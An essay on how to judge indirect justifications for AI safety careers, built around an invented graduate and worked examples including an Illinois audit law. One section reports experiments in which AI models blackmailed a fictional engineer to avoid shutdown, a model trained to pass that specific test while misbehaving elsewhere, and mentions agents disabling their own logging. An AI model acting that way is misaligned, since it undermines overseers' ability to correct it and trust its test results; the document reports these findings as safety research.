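# Testing indirect justifications for careers in AI safety

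## What counts as direct risk reduction, and what counts as an indirect justification

AI safety is the field concerned with reducing the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm, including human extinction. The number of people working on it full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some of these people build safeguards, test models or draft rules. Others, along with many who want to join the field, study, collect credentials, meet people, or recruit and train newcomers. They expect this to lead to safeguards, tests and rules later, often produced by other people. That can be a good reason to do the work, but it can also be mistaken, and the mistake may take years to notice.

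Hanna, an invented example, finished a statistics degree three years ago. Since then she has taken two online courses on AI safety and one on machine learning, gone to five conferences, and helped run a student group with about sixty members. She thinks of all this as work to reduce risk from AI. What evidence would show that the risk is any lower than if she had become an actuary?

Her certificates show that she finished the courses, and the attendance sheets show that people came. Neither outcome affects the risk unless something further happens, and she needs to be able to say what that is.

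### The basic terms

Direct work, or first-order risk reduction, is work whose own output changes a system, a decision, a rule or a defence, with the aim of lowering the risk from AI. For example, an engineer writes a program that watches an AI company's automated agents for attempts to switch off their own logging, and the company runs it. Or a civil servant drafts a rule that requires developers to report serious incidents, and the rule comes into force. *Direct work*, an entry on the EA Forum, includes jobs outside charities, in government and for-profit companies, as well as support work that makes colleagues more productive. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

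An indirect, or second-order, justification is a claim that work is worthwhile because it will enable someone to do direct work later or elsewhere. Hanna has two. She is learning machine learning so that in a couple of years she can build monitors like the engineer's, and she runs the student group so that some of its members will go into AI policy. The label applies to individual reasons, so one job can have both direct and indirect justifications. If the engineer adds that her job is good for her reputation, that reason is indirect.

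The line between direct and indirect work is blurrier than the definitions make it look. A published method for detecting deception in AI models doesn't reduce risk until somebody uses it. The endpoint is easier to see in global health. *EA meta is important* defines "meta" work, the movement's usual term for indirect work, as anything at least one level above an intervention that itself improves or saves lives. Its example of direct work is a charity that helps countries screen pregnant women for syphilis and treat them with penicillin. AI safety has no patients to treat, so we have to count steps from an endpoint such as a safeguard in use or a rule in force. The unused detection method is one step short of that endpoint, so its author needs the same kind of justification as Hanna, though a shorter one.

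Some chains are much longer. Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, described paying someone to find volunteer mentors, who would advise student chapters, which would recruit students, who would graduate and give money to effective charities. He counted this as five steps away from the actual impact. He had funded a version of it himself and didn't think the length of the chain made it a bad bet, but he wanted plans to get more scrutiny with each added step.

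Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives two examples from outside AI. In the first, a fundraiser brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so the money would probably have gone to another charity, and the fundraiser has done good only if their charity makes better use of it. The second is Scared Straight, an American programme to keep children out of crime, which made things worse. Offending fell among the children who took part, so the programme looked like a success, but it fell faster in a comparison group who didn't take part. Similarly, if three members of Hanna's student group now work in AI safety and two of them would have done so anyway, the group can take credit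 for one at most.

A theory of impact, often called a theory of change, is the stated chain of causes from what a person does now to a reduction in risk. In the engineer's short chain, the monitor flags an agent that is tampering with its logs, a person reads the flag, and the company stops the agent before it does damage. Hanna's chain runs from her courses to a fellowship, then a job testing models, then a test that uncovers a dangerous ability, and finally a company holding back a release because of what the test found. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, has required its fellows to write down a theory of change. According to its *Program Overview*, each fellow does this about a month in, as part of a short plan that also includes a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) and a list of things to deliver.

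Bye (2020), writing on career planning, treats a theory of this sort as a hypothesis, a best guess about how to cause the change one wants. She also notes a trade-off. When it is obvious what needs doing, someone more experienced is probably already doing it, so a newcomer adds little. A newcomer may add a lot where the need is less obvious, but has to guess what would help. So a convincing chain doesn't prove that a plan would have a large counterfactual impact, and Hanna shouldn't drop a plan merely because some of its links are guesses, though she should know which ones are.

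### Five kinds of indirect claim

Most indirect justifications rest on one or more of five claims, each of which is sometimes right. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts of how people Bergal considers high-impact came to their jobs. She funds capacity-building work at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and she says she partly cherry-picked the accounts. The accounts are good evidence that these routes exist, but they don't show how many people tried the same routes without success.

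Field-building means recruiting, training, funding or connecting other people so that more of them do direct work. The case for it is that a person has only one career to contribute, but can add a second by bringing in an equally able colleague.

Upskilling is time spent acquiring skills for later work, and it can be sound because much direct work requires skills that people have to learn first. Marius Hobbhahn took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He then went through MATS, concluded that nobody was testing models for a kind of deception that worried him, and founded Apollo Research to do it.

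Career capital is a wider stock, made up of skills, credentials, connections, reputation and savings. What it adds to upskilling is mostly permission. Some government posts require a law or policy degree, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, notes, and an able person without the degree will not get to do the work. 80,000 Hours built career capital into a scoring model, which EA Forum's *Career framework* entry sets out. In symbols it comes to this:

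value of a career option = (career capital + role impact + supportive conditions) × personal fit

Because the terms in the bracket are added together, a job with no impact of its own can still score well on career capital alone. That seems right for a year or two, but it would be odd for a whole career, since career capital doesn't reduce the risk until someone uses it.

Networking can be a sound justification because much of the hiring in small fields happens among people who know each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that personal connections are the most promising way into the field for generalists, whom the research fellowships mostly don't admit. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he probably owes his job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat.

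Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, when more is known. Neel Nanda nearly took a job in finance after university, but instead spent a year doing three AI safety internships. By his account, the first had almost no impact, but the year taught him what the work was like and that he could get a job doing it. He then joined Anthropic, found a kind of research that suited him, and now works at Google DeepMind. Keeping his options open was valuable because he learned something in the meantime and then made a choice.

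### False, untested, untestable, insincere

People who distrust indirect work tend to have one of four complaints, and each calls for a different response. Suppose Hanna says that her student group is sending people into AI safety.

Her claim may be false, either because nobody went or because those who did had already made up their minds before they joined. It may also be untested, if no one recorded what the members did next. Many claims in the field are untested. Fellowships seem to be the usual way for researchers to enter AI safety, yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds little information on what share of technical fellows go on to build careers there. An untested claim may well be true, and someone could check hers by emailing the members and recording their answers in a spreadsheet.

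Hanna might say instead that her work may influence her members at any point in their lives. That claim is untestable, because nothing that happens could count against it. She can usually make it testable by adding a number and a date, such as "at least two members in full-time safety jobs by next December".

A justification is insincere if the speaker would carry on just the same after learning that it was false. Wildeford suspected a mild form of this in donors, himself included, who gave to meta-charities partly to avoid the hard work of deciding which cause was best. An insincere justification may still be true. Even if Hanna runs the group because her friends are in it, the group may still send people into good jobs. She may also be sincere and wrong. We need separate evidence to go from "nobody has checked" to "it doesn't work", and from there to "they know it doesn't".

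### The organisations, the money and the time

Five organisations come up often in arguments about indirect work. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and in 2025 it made AI its main focus, as its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is the largest funder of AI safety work. MATS pairs fellows with research mentors, pays them a stipend, and in 2026 moved to three fellowships a year. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses, which by its own count more than 10,000 people have taken. AI Safety Camp is a part-time, mostly online programme in which small teams try out a research project over a few months.

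Bergal lists 80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot Impact among the organisations her team funds, so much of the published evidence on indirect work comes from groups that fund it or do it. This doesn't suggest that the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether anyone looked for failures.

Bergal's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's grant-making capacity on AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked full time in the whole field a year earlier, and reports a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Bergal nonetheless thinks that many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others. If she is wrong,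 her advice takes able people away from the research and policy work that recruitment is meant to support.

How soon the work pays off also matters. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AGI (AI roughly as capable as people across the board) will arrive within a decade, and suggests that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons". A plan that pays off in fifteen years depends on the danger not arriving sooner. Bergal answers that newcomers often do useful work in under a year. If so, short timelines count against slow preparation much more than against indirect work in general.

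### Why nobody can watch the risk go down

All of this would be easier if someone could measure the risk before and after. Other fields come close to doing so. In Bangladesh, for example, a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30% (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For catastrophic risks, Coefficient Giving says it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative, and it relies instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other.

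It is hard to tell whether work reduced the risk, partly because a catastrophe on this scale happens once or not at all. Suppose one person's work cut its probability from 10% to 9.9%, which would be an extraordinary feat. If the catastrophe never comes, that outcome had a probability of 90.1% with the work and 90% without it. The ratio is about 1.001, so the good outcome is almost no evidence that the work helped. A disaster that people prevent also tends to look, in hindsight, like one that was never going to happen.

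Theory doesn't fill the gap either. Kovarik (2024) examines the idea that an AI which pursues an imperfectly specified goal hard enough will cause human extinction, and sets out conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the arguments for it. Each condition makes the model much more complex, and he concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real. Forecasters face a similar problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are elusive, and proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgements. This makes a skill measurable, but forecasters who predict each other perfectly can still be wrong about the world.

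People disagree about how far this excuses anyone from checking. In an EA Forum discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one participant argued that work on the long-run future has no concrete feedback loops, so donors can only judge people's track records and reasoning. Another, who works on early detection of pandemics, thought this much too strong because projects have earlier steps that people can check. For example, his own team can test whether its methods detect known viruses in genetic sequencing data. The first participant replied that such results are several proxies removed from the goal, because one would also need to know how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen and how much early warning would help.

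A third participant put numbers on the whole chain. He gave a bill to regulate the training of the most powerful models a 4% chance of passing and guessed that it would then cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 400 "microdooms", or 400 millionths, in the probability of catastrophe. He called the estimate terrible and added that a badly drafted law might instead raise the risk by five percentage points. With the same 4% chance of passing, the bill would then increase expected risk by 2,000 microdooms. An estimate like this makes the assumptions visible, but nobody has measured either factor, and even the sign of the result is uncertain.

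The sceptic seems right about the last step, from a safeguard in use to a lower chance of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that step, so even direct work has to rely on argument for it. The engineer can show that the company runs her monitor and that it catches staged attempts at tampering, but she can't show that the world is safer. Hanna's plan depends on the same step, but it also depends on earlier ones that are ordinary facts about people and institutions: whether a member took the job, whether he would have taken it anyway, and whether anyone used what he built. Hanna could have asked about these, and the difficulty of observing catastrophic risk doesn't excuse her for not doing so.

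## Working backwards from a concrete reduction in risk

Hanna chose her courses, conferences and student group because they were open to her and related to AI safety. She worked out how they might lower the risk only afterwards. Backchaining reverses that order by starting from a concrete change that would plausibly lower the risk. The planner asks what would have to happen just before that change, then repeats the question for each earlier step until she reaches something she can do now.

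### Six questions

The chain nearly always runs through other people, so much of the work consists of finding out what they need. In order, the planner asks:

1. What is the endpoint?
2. Who would have to do something differently to bring it about?
3. What stops them now?
4. Which role would put someone in a position to remove that obstacle?
5. What does the role require?
6. What can I do about those requirements this quarter?

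Suppose Hanna's endpoint is that an AI company holds back a model because a test shows it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Whoever signs off the company's releases would have to act differently. Hanna asks two people who run such tests what gets in the way, and they tell her the results are often too noisy to settle an argument. A model that answers 22 out of 40 questions correctly scores 55%, but with so few questions its true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. If the company's threshold is 50%, an executive who wants to release the model can fairly call the result inconclusive. With about 380 questions, the margin would shrink to five points either way.

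So the role is on a testing team, designing tests that settle the matter. It requires statistics, which Hanna has, and practice in running tests on AI models, which she lacks. This quarter she could take a published test, work out whether it had enough questions to support its conclusion, and send the result to the same two people. If they reply that executives ignore the tests anyway, she has chosen the wrong role, but she will have found out after a few weekends of work instead of a master's degree.

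People tend to skip the question about obstacles. Better statistics won't sway an executive who has already decided to release, even though "better tests" sounds useful whatever the obstacle is. A planner who hasn't asked what stops the decision-maker is guessing about a step the rest of the plan depends on.

### Where the method comes from

The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz distinguished a theory of change, which works backwards from a goal, from a theory of action, which works forwards from what someone already knows how to do. A blogger who wants a smaller defence budget and follows a theory of action will write a blog post about it, and an academic will publish a paper. Swartz thought they should start from the smaller budget and ask what concrete steps would bring it about. Congress has to pass the budget, so they would need to work out which members would have to vote differently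 and what would persuade them.

*Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* describes a common mistake in which people look through the careers they were already considering and pick the one that looks most like helping. Because they drew up the list before looking at the goal, the most useful option may not be on it.

Computer scientists had formalised a similar procedure, means-ends analysis, decades earlier. The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s, compared the present state with the goal and searched for an action that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that action, removing the block became the next goal. Charities also plan programmes backwards from a goal, and a common mistake is to choose an intermediate step, such as more immunisations, as the goal instead of better health.

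In AI safety, *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* starts with the goal of making humanity less likely to wipe itself out with superintelligent AI and works backwards to two paths. A plan can raise the chance that people build such a system safely or lower the chance that they build it unsafely, and the essay rejects any plan unlikely to do either. But one can argue that almost any project in the field would help with one of these, so the two paths do little to separate good plans from bad ones until someone spells out the steps from the project to the outcome.

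### A technical chain: how Anthropic trains Claude

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. One of its own models, Claude Opus 4, did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company went from these results to a change in its training.

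The reduction in risk comes from Anthropic training the models it releases to behave less harmfully when they act on their own, including in situations nobody has tested. This required the staff who choose the training data to do something differently. They already wanted to fix the problem, but they didn't know what caused the behaviour or which fixes would work outside the scenarios where they had caught it. They therefore needed a researcher who could find out, with access to the company's models and the skill to run many small training experiments. An outsider who wanted such a job could have begun by repeating the blackmail experiment on a model with public weights.

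The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour or had merely failed to cover it, and the evidence favoured the second explanation. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model used tools and acted on its own. In a related scenario about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was defaulting to how AIs behave in stories from its training data.

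They first tried the obvious fix, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test. Averaged over three such tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. They matched that result with one twenty-eighth of the data by training on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice.

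Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment that didn't resemble their training. Anthropic had trained an earlier release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on imitations of the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first release to use the newer methods. A team whose endpoint was "no blackmail on the test" would have stopped at Sonnet 4.5.

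*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 is the other model that Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, so its score is weaker evidence than those of later models.

The weakest link is the inference from how the models behave in these tests to how they behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests miss. Anthropic has since published a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use, so perfect scores on the blackmail test don't mean that the models always behave as intended. Still, the chain reaches a tested change in how a company trains the models it sells, which is further than most plans get.

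### A policy chain: audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties start in 2028. Developers of the most powerful models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must then publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

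A policy researcher working backwards in early 2025 might have wanted an auditor to catch a company skipping a safety test it had promised to run, and the company to run the test before its next release. Few companies would invite such an auditor unprompted, so she would need state legislators to require one. Advocates had pushed for compulsory audits in California and New York, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, neither state's law kept the provision.

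In Illinois the tech lobby objected that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled standards. Part of this objection raises a factual question, which is whether anyone could do the audits. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) had addressed that question a year earlier in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Their candidates included the big accounting firms and organisations that test models, and they suggested that a company could hire one of each. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, gave a similar answer when the question came up there. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), he had consulted the House's legal staff, and a working group of lawmakers had looked into whether suitable firms existed. They concluded that both small specialist firms and large accounting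 firms could do the work, and kept the audit clause. Amendments spelled out the auditors' qualifications and protected companies' confidential information. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

The role that removed the obstacle was thus close to the legislature and needed someone who understood auditing well enough to answer an objection in the few weeks when the answer mattered. The researcher's task for the quarter might have been to call the office of a bill's sponsor and ask which objection they couldn't answer.

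It is much harder to say who made the difference. Didech's answer resembles the paper's, but that doesn't show that he or his staff had read it. Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and other advocates supported the audit clause. But OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill throughout, and Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that lawmakers were seeking a de facto national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. An advocate could hardly take credit for the whole law, but she might deserve some credit for the audit clause, since it had failed twice before.

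This chain is most likely to break between the audit and the reduction in risk. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Homewood and colleagues draw the same distinction between compliance and adequacy, and warn that a review can create a false sense of security. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that some published frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. The word "may" means the company complies whether or not it seeks that input. Even for a clear violation, the civil penalty is at most $3 million, or 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

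Congress might also block the audits before anyone has carried one out. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. A revision one of its sponsors proposed in November would instead let stronger state laws stand. A planner who wants the Illinois audits to happen would now do well to find out who is deciding between the two versions.

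### Reaching the endpoint without lowering the risk

Direct work needs checking as well as indirect work, because it can't be assumed to reduce risk reliably. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they say that fully aligning the most capable models will also take other methods.

A commenter on Bergal's essay about capacity-building goes further, arguing that very little of the field's impact comes from its research. He thinks most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and how high the stakes are, and some comes from tools that might help countries or companies coordinate. He considers most current alignment work useless, but says the same of most work in any field.

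In another forum discussion, an outsider to the field argued that companies might have done much of this research without a safety movement, because they have commercial reasons to make their models reliable and to understand how they work. Defenders of the movement replied with a list of better-staffed government institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes. Another participant pointed out that these are all intermediate steps, while the outsider had asked about the final result, a reduction in risk.

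The commercial argument has some force in the Claude case. Businesses don't want an assistant that blackmails their staff, so Anthropic would surely have done something about the problem. But it might well have settled for training on the test, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and the research gave it a reason not to. That contribution is real, but much smaller than stopping Claude from blackmailing people. Kutasov and colleagues say that models weren't yet capable enough for failures like this one to be catastrophic, so the work's effect on the largest risks depends on whether the methods keep working in stronger models.

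If the commenter is right about research, Hanna should look for endpoints among changes in what officials and the public understand. She would still have to say which official, what he would do differently, and what stops him from doing it now.

### Researchers and advocates

One advocate of AI regulation in the United States thinks that policy research in particular rarely influences decisions. Using job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of about 202 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argues that advocates should outnumber researchers, because laws change when someone persuades lawmakers, and research helps by making the persuaders more effective. When there are few advocates, he thinks an additional researcher would do more good by becoming one. He adds that much of the research doesn't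 discuss any particular law. It helps other analysts, who help the people drafting a bill, who help the people promoting it, and the effect gets smaller at each step.

A little algebra shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Let there be *a* advocates and *r* researchers, and suppose that each advocate's effect grows in proportion to *r* raised to some power *β*. The total effect is then

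*a* × *r*^*β*

For a fixed number of people, this is largest when *r*/*a* = *β*. If doubling the amount of research doubles what each advocate achieves, *β* is 1 and the best split is one researcher per advocate. A split of 3.6 researchers per advocate would be best only if doubling the research made each advocate about twelve times as effective, which is hard to believe.

The argument is weaker in assuming that research has an effect only through advocates. The count leaves out government employees, but in Illinois, House staff and a working group of lawmakers looked into whether auditors existed. Some policy research can also have an effect without a law. Homewood and colleagues wrote largely for AI companies, which can commission a review themselves, and Anthropic and another developer, G42, had already committed to doing so. The advocate also had a stake in the question, because most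 of the field's institutional donors had turned down his organisation. He did not publish his list of names, so the count is hard to check.

Even so, he seems right that many researchers have no particular reader in mind. He suggests that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month and what any of those officials will now do differently. A researcher with no answer may still be doing useful work, but she hasn't yet connected her paper to a decision.

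### When nobody can name the endpoint

Some research is too early to plan by working backwards from a concrete reduction in risk. A mathematician trying to define what it means for an AI to have a goal can't say which company will use the definition, or for what. A more distant endpoint can be reached in more ways, and many different steps could lead to each of them. Planners who fix on one distant ending can do badly. Before the Second World War, the Japanese navy planned for a single decisive battle. The United States had similar ideas, but heavy losses at Pearl Harbor forced it to improvise, and it advanced island by island, which worked far better. American commanders still knew that taking each island would bring the next one within reach.

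Early research can use the same kind of intermediate goal. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* suggests milestones that would help on many routes, and groups what a civilisation needs into progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to hold back from building more capable systems. The mathematician might say that people who test models have no way to settle arguments about whether a system is pursuing a goal or only imitating that pursuit, and that her definition would let them tell the difference. She has named a user and an obstacle, and she can check both with the testers.

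Useful findings also come by accident. The blackmail experiment became a test case for improving Claude's training, but it seems to have had a different original purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results vivid enough to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it. Careers also take unplanned turns. 80,000 Hours' *How to figure out your next career step* recommends working both backwards and forwards, and observes that successful careers have often involved a lot of working forwards, partly because the best later roles are hard to predict.

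This is a good argument for leaving room in a plan but a poor one for choosing any particular plan, because something useful might come of almost anything, including Hanna's life as an actuary. To favour one kind of exploring over another, she would need some reason to expect more lucky accidents from it. The blackmail experiment suggests one possible reason. Its designers already had a user in mind and worked alongside the people who train the models, so when the result turned out to have a second use, someone could act on it. But this is only one successful case, and nobody collects stories of experiments that led nowhere.

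The hardest objection to answer seems to be that anyone can invent a neat chain for anything. Hanna's student group holds a pizza night, a member brings her flatmate, the flatmate joins the foreign ministry, and ten years later she helps to negotiate a treaty on AI. Each step is possible. The two worked chains above deserve some of the same suspicion, because the links are easy to find once the law has passed or the model has been released. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* treats the lack of any concrete story as a very bad sign, which seems right, but having one is only weak evidence for a plan.

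Two features help distinguish a plan from a plausible story. A plan includes people who exist now and could say no, such as the testers who might tell Hanna that noise isn't their problem. It also changes what the planner does. If Hanna works backwards from a treaty and concludes that her best next step is the pizza night she had already booked, she has probably started from the pizza night without noticing.

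A looser chain is acceptable, then, but it can't be empty. A reply to *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* gives WikiLeaks as an example of a theory of change with no sequence of planned steps, only a belief that one particular mechanism would bring change. That may be enough to start with if the planner can say what the mechanism is and who would behave differently if it worked. She should also know which link she trusts least and have a way to learn more about it soon. *Theory of change as a hypothesis* recommends treating the chain as a hypothesis, which is possible only if the chain is concrete enough for evidence to show that it is wrong.

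Hanna could do this for the student group in an afternoon. She believes that meeting people who already work in AI safety leads some students to apply for jobs they would otherwise never have considered. The students are the people who would act differently, and she is least sure that they would never have considered those jobs otherwise. She could ask each new member this week what they plan to do after graduating, and write down the answers before the group has a chance to influence their plans.

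## Deciding in advance what evidence would count against the plan

Asking new members what they plan to do after graduating will give Hanna something to compare their later careers with, but she could still explain almost any result in the group's favor. If five of them take jobs in AI safety, she can say the group worked, and if none do, she can say it gave them ideas that will matter later. To learn anything from the comparison, she has to decide beforehand which result would count against the group.

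An indirect claim needs a number and a date to be testable, but it also has to imply a prediction that would be less likely to come true if the claim were false. Hanna could predict that by December most of her group's members will say they care about AI safety, but people who join such a group usually care already, so she would expect the same answer if the group had no effect. A better prediction would be that by next December at least two members who didn't mention AI safety when they joined will have applied for jobs in it. This prediction could easily turn out to be wrong, and probably would if the group had no effect.

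### Theories that fit everything

In *Science* (1957), a lecture on what separates science from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper recalled working with the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Popper told him about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that this new case had presumably made his experience thousand-and-one-fold.

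Popper suspected that Adler's earlier thousand cases were no sounder. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that the theory would fail to explain, and he came to see this as its weakness, although its admirers thought it was the theory's great strength.

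Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light bends as it passes the Sun, so stars near the Sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If they hadn't, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else.

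Hanna's account of her student group can easily become like Adler's and count every outcome as a success. If a member becomes a policy adviser, she can say the group inspired him, and if he becomes a banker, she can say that he will bring an awareness of AI risk to finance and may donate.

Imre Lakatos argued in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that Popper's standard ignored how scientists behave. They don't drop a good theory whenever a fact contradicts it. Newton's theory couldn't properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it, and physicists were right to keep it. Lakatos looked instead at how people defend a theory against contrary evidence. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They saved the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which anyone with a good telescope could check.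 They worked out where the planet had to be and found Neptune.

Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, they found an explanation. Lakatos complained that such explanations were "all cooked up after the event" and led to no new predictions that came true. He called a research programme degenerating if its supporters adjust it only to fit facts they already know.

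So Hanna may explain a failure, as long as her explanation implies something she hasn't yet checked. Suppose a team that tests AI models turns her down and she blames a hiring freeze. If she's right, the team shouldn't have hired anyone else with her skills this spring, and she should get further when the freeze ends. She can check the first point with one email. If the team hired two statisticians in April, her explanation has failed too.

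### How far one result should move a belief

A sound career plan can fail through bad luck, so a missed prediction should usually lower Hanna's confidence without destroying it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write *H* for the claim that the plan works and *E* for the evidence. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Then:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) / [*P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) + *P*(not *H*) × *P*(*E* | not *H*)]

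The top line is the probability that the plan works and the evidence turns up. The bottom line is the probability that the evidence turns up, whether or not the plan works.

Hanna's claim is that her courses are making her able to do useful work testing AI models. She starts at 50%, and the evidence is that by month 12 she has no paid or published work. This could happen even if the plan is working, because contracts are scarce and reviewers are slow, so she gives it a probability of 0.3. If the plan isn't working, she gives it 0.9. Her new level of belief is

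0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

If she does have paid or published work by then, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, and her belief rises to 87.5%. Before month 12, she puts her chance of missing at 60% and of succeeding at 40%. Weighted by these chances, her two possible later beliefs average 50%, which is where she started. The average equals her starting belief whatever numbers she chooses, so if a good result would support the plan, a bad one must count against it.

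If both probabilities are equal, say 0.6, her belief stays at 50%, because the result at month 12 is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Course certificates often have this problem. Hanna finishes what she starts, so she would have the certificate whether or not the course had made her employable.

The belief should change according to the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.3 to 0.9, or one to three. A supporter who began at 80% should fall to 57%, and a sceptic who began at 20% should fall to 8%. They still disagree about the plan, but they can agree in advance on how much the result should count.

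The weak point is that Hanna has guessed the probabilities. She could improve the guess by asking two people who hire for these jobs how many of their recruits had nothing to show after a year. A wrong guess would affect how far her belief falls more than whether it falls. If the 0.3 should have been 0.5, her belief falls to 36% instead of 25%. She needs to write the numbers down before month 12, because after a miss she may find it easy to believe that hardly anyone publishes in their first year.

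A belief of 25% isn't enough reason for her to quit, either. Whether she should quit also depends on how much good the plan would do if it worked, and on what else she could do with the time.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as a government's decision not to use nuclear weapons, that they can't rerun. In a method called process tracing, they look within the case for evidence that would distinguish one explanation from its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts tests of an explanation by what passing and failing each one would imply.

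A hoop test is one that a true claim has to pass. Failing it nearly eliminates the claim, but passing does little to confirm it. If Hanna's courses are preparing her to test models, she should be able to repeat a published test on a publicly available model without help by the time she finishes them. If she can't, something is badly wrong with the plan, but success would support it only weakly, because many people who can do this will never get a job on a testing team.

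A smoking gun strongly confirms a claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly. For example, a testing team that has never met Hanna might read her analysis of one of its tests and change the test because of it. That would be hard to explain if she had learned nothing useful. But most people on a sound plan won't have managed this after a year, so she needn't worry much if it doesn't happen.

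With some invented probabilities, and a starting belief of 50%, the tests compare as follows:

| Result by month 12 | Probability if the plan works | Probability if it doesn't | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a published test unaided (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A team changes a test because of her work (smoking gun) | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Has paid or published work | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 25% |

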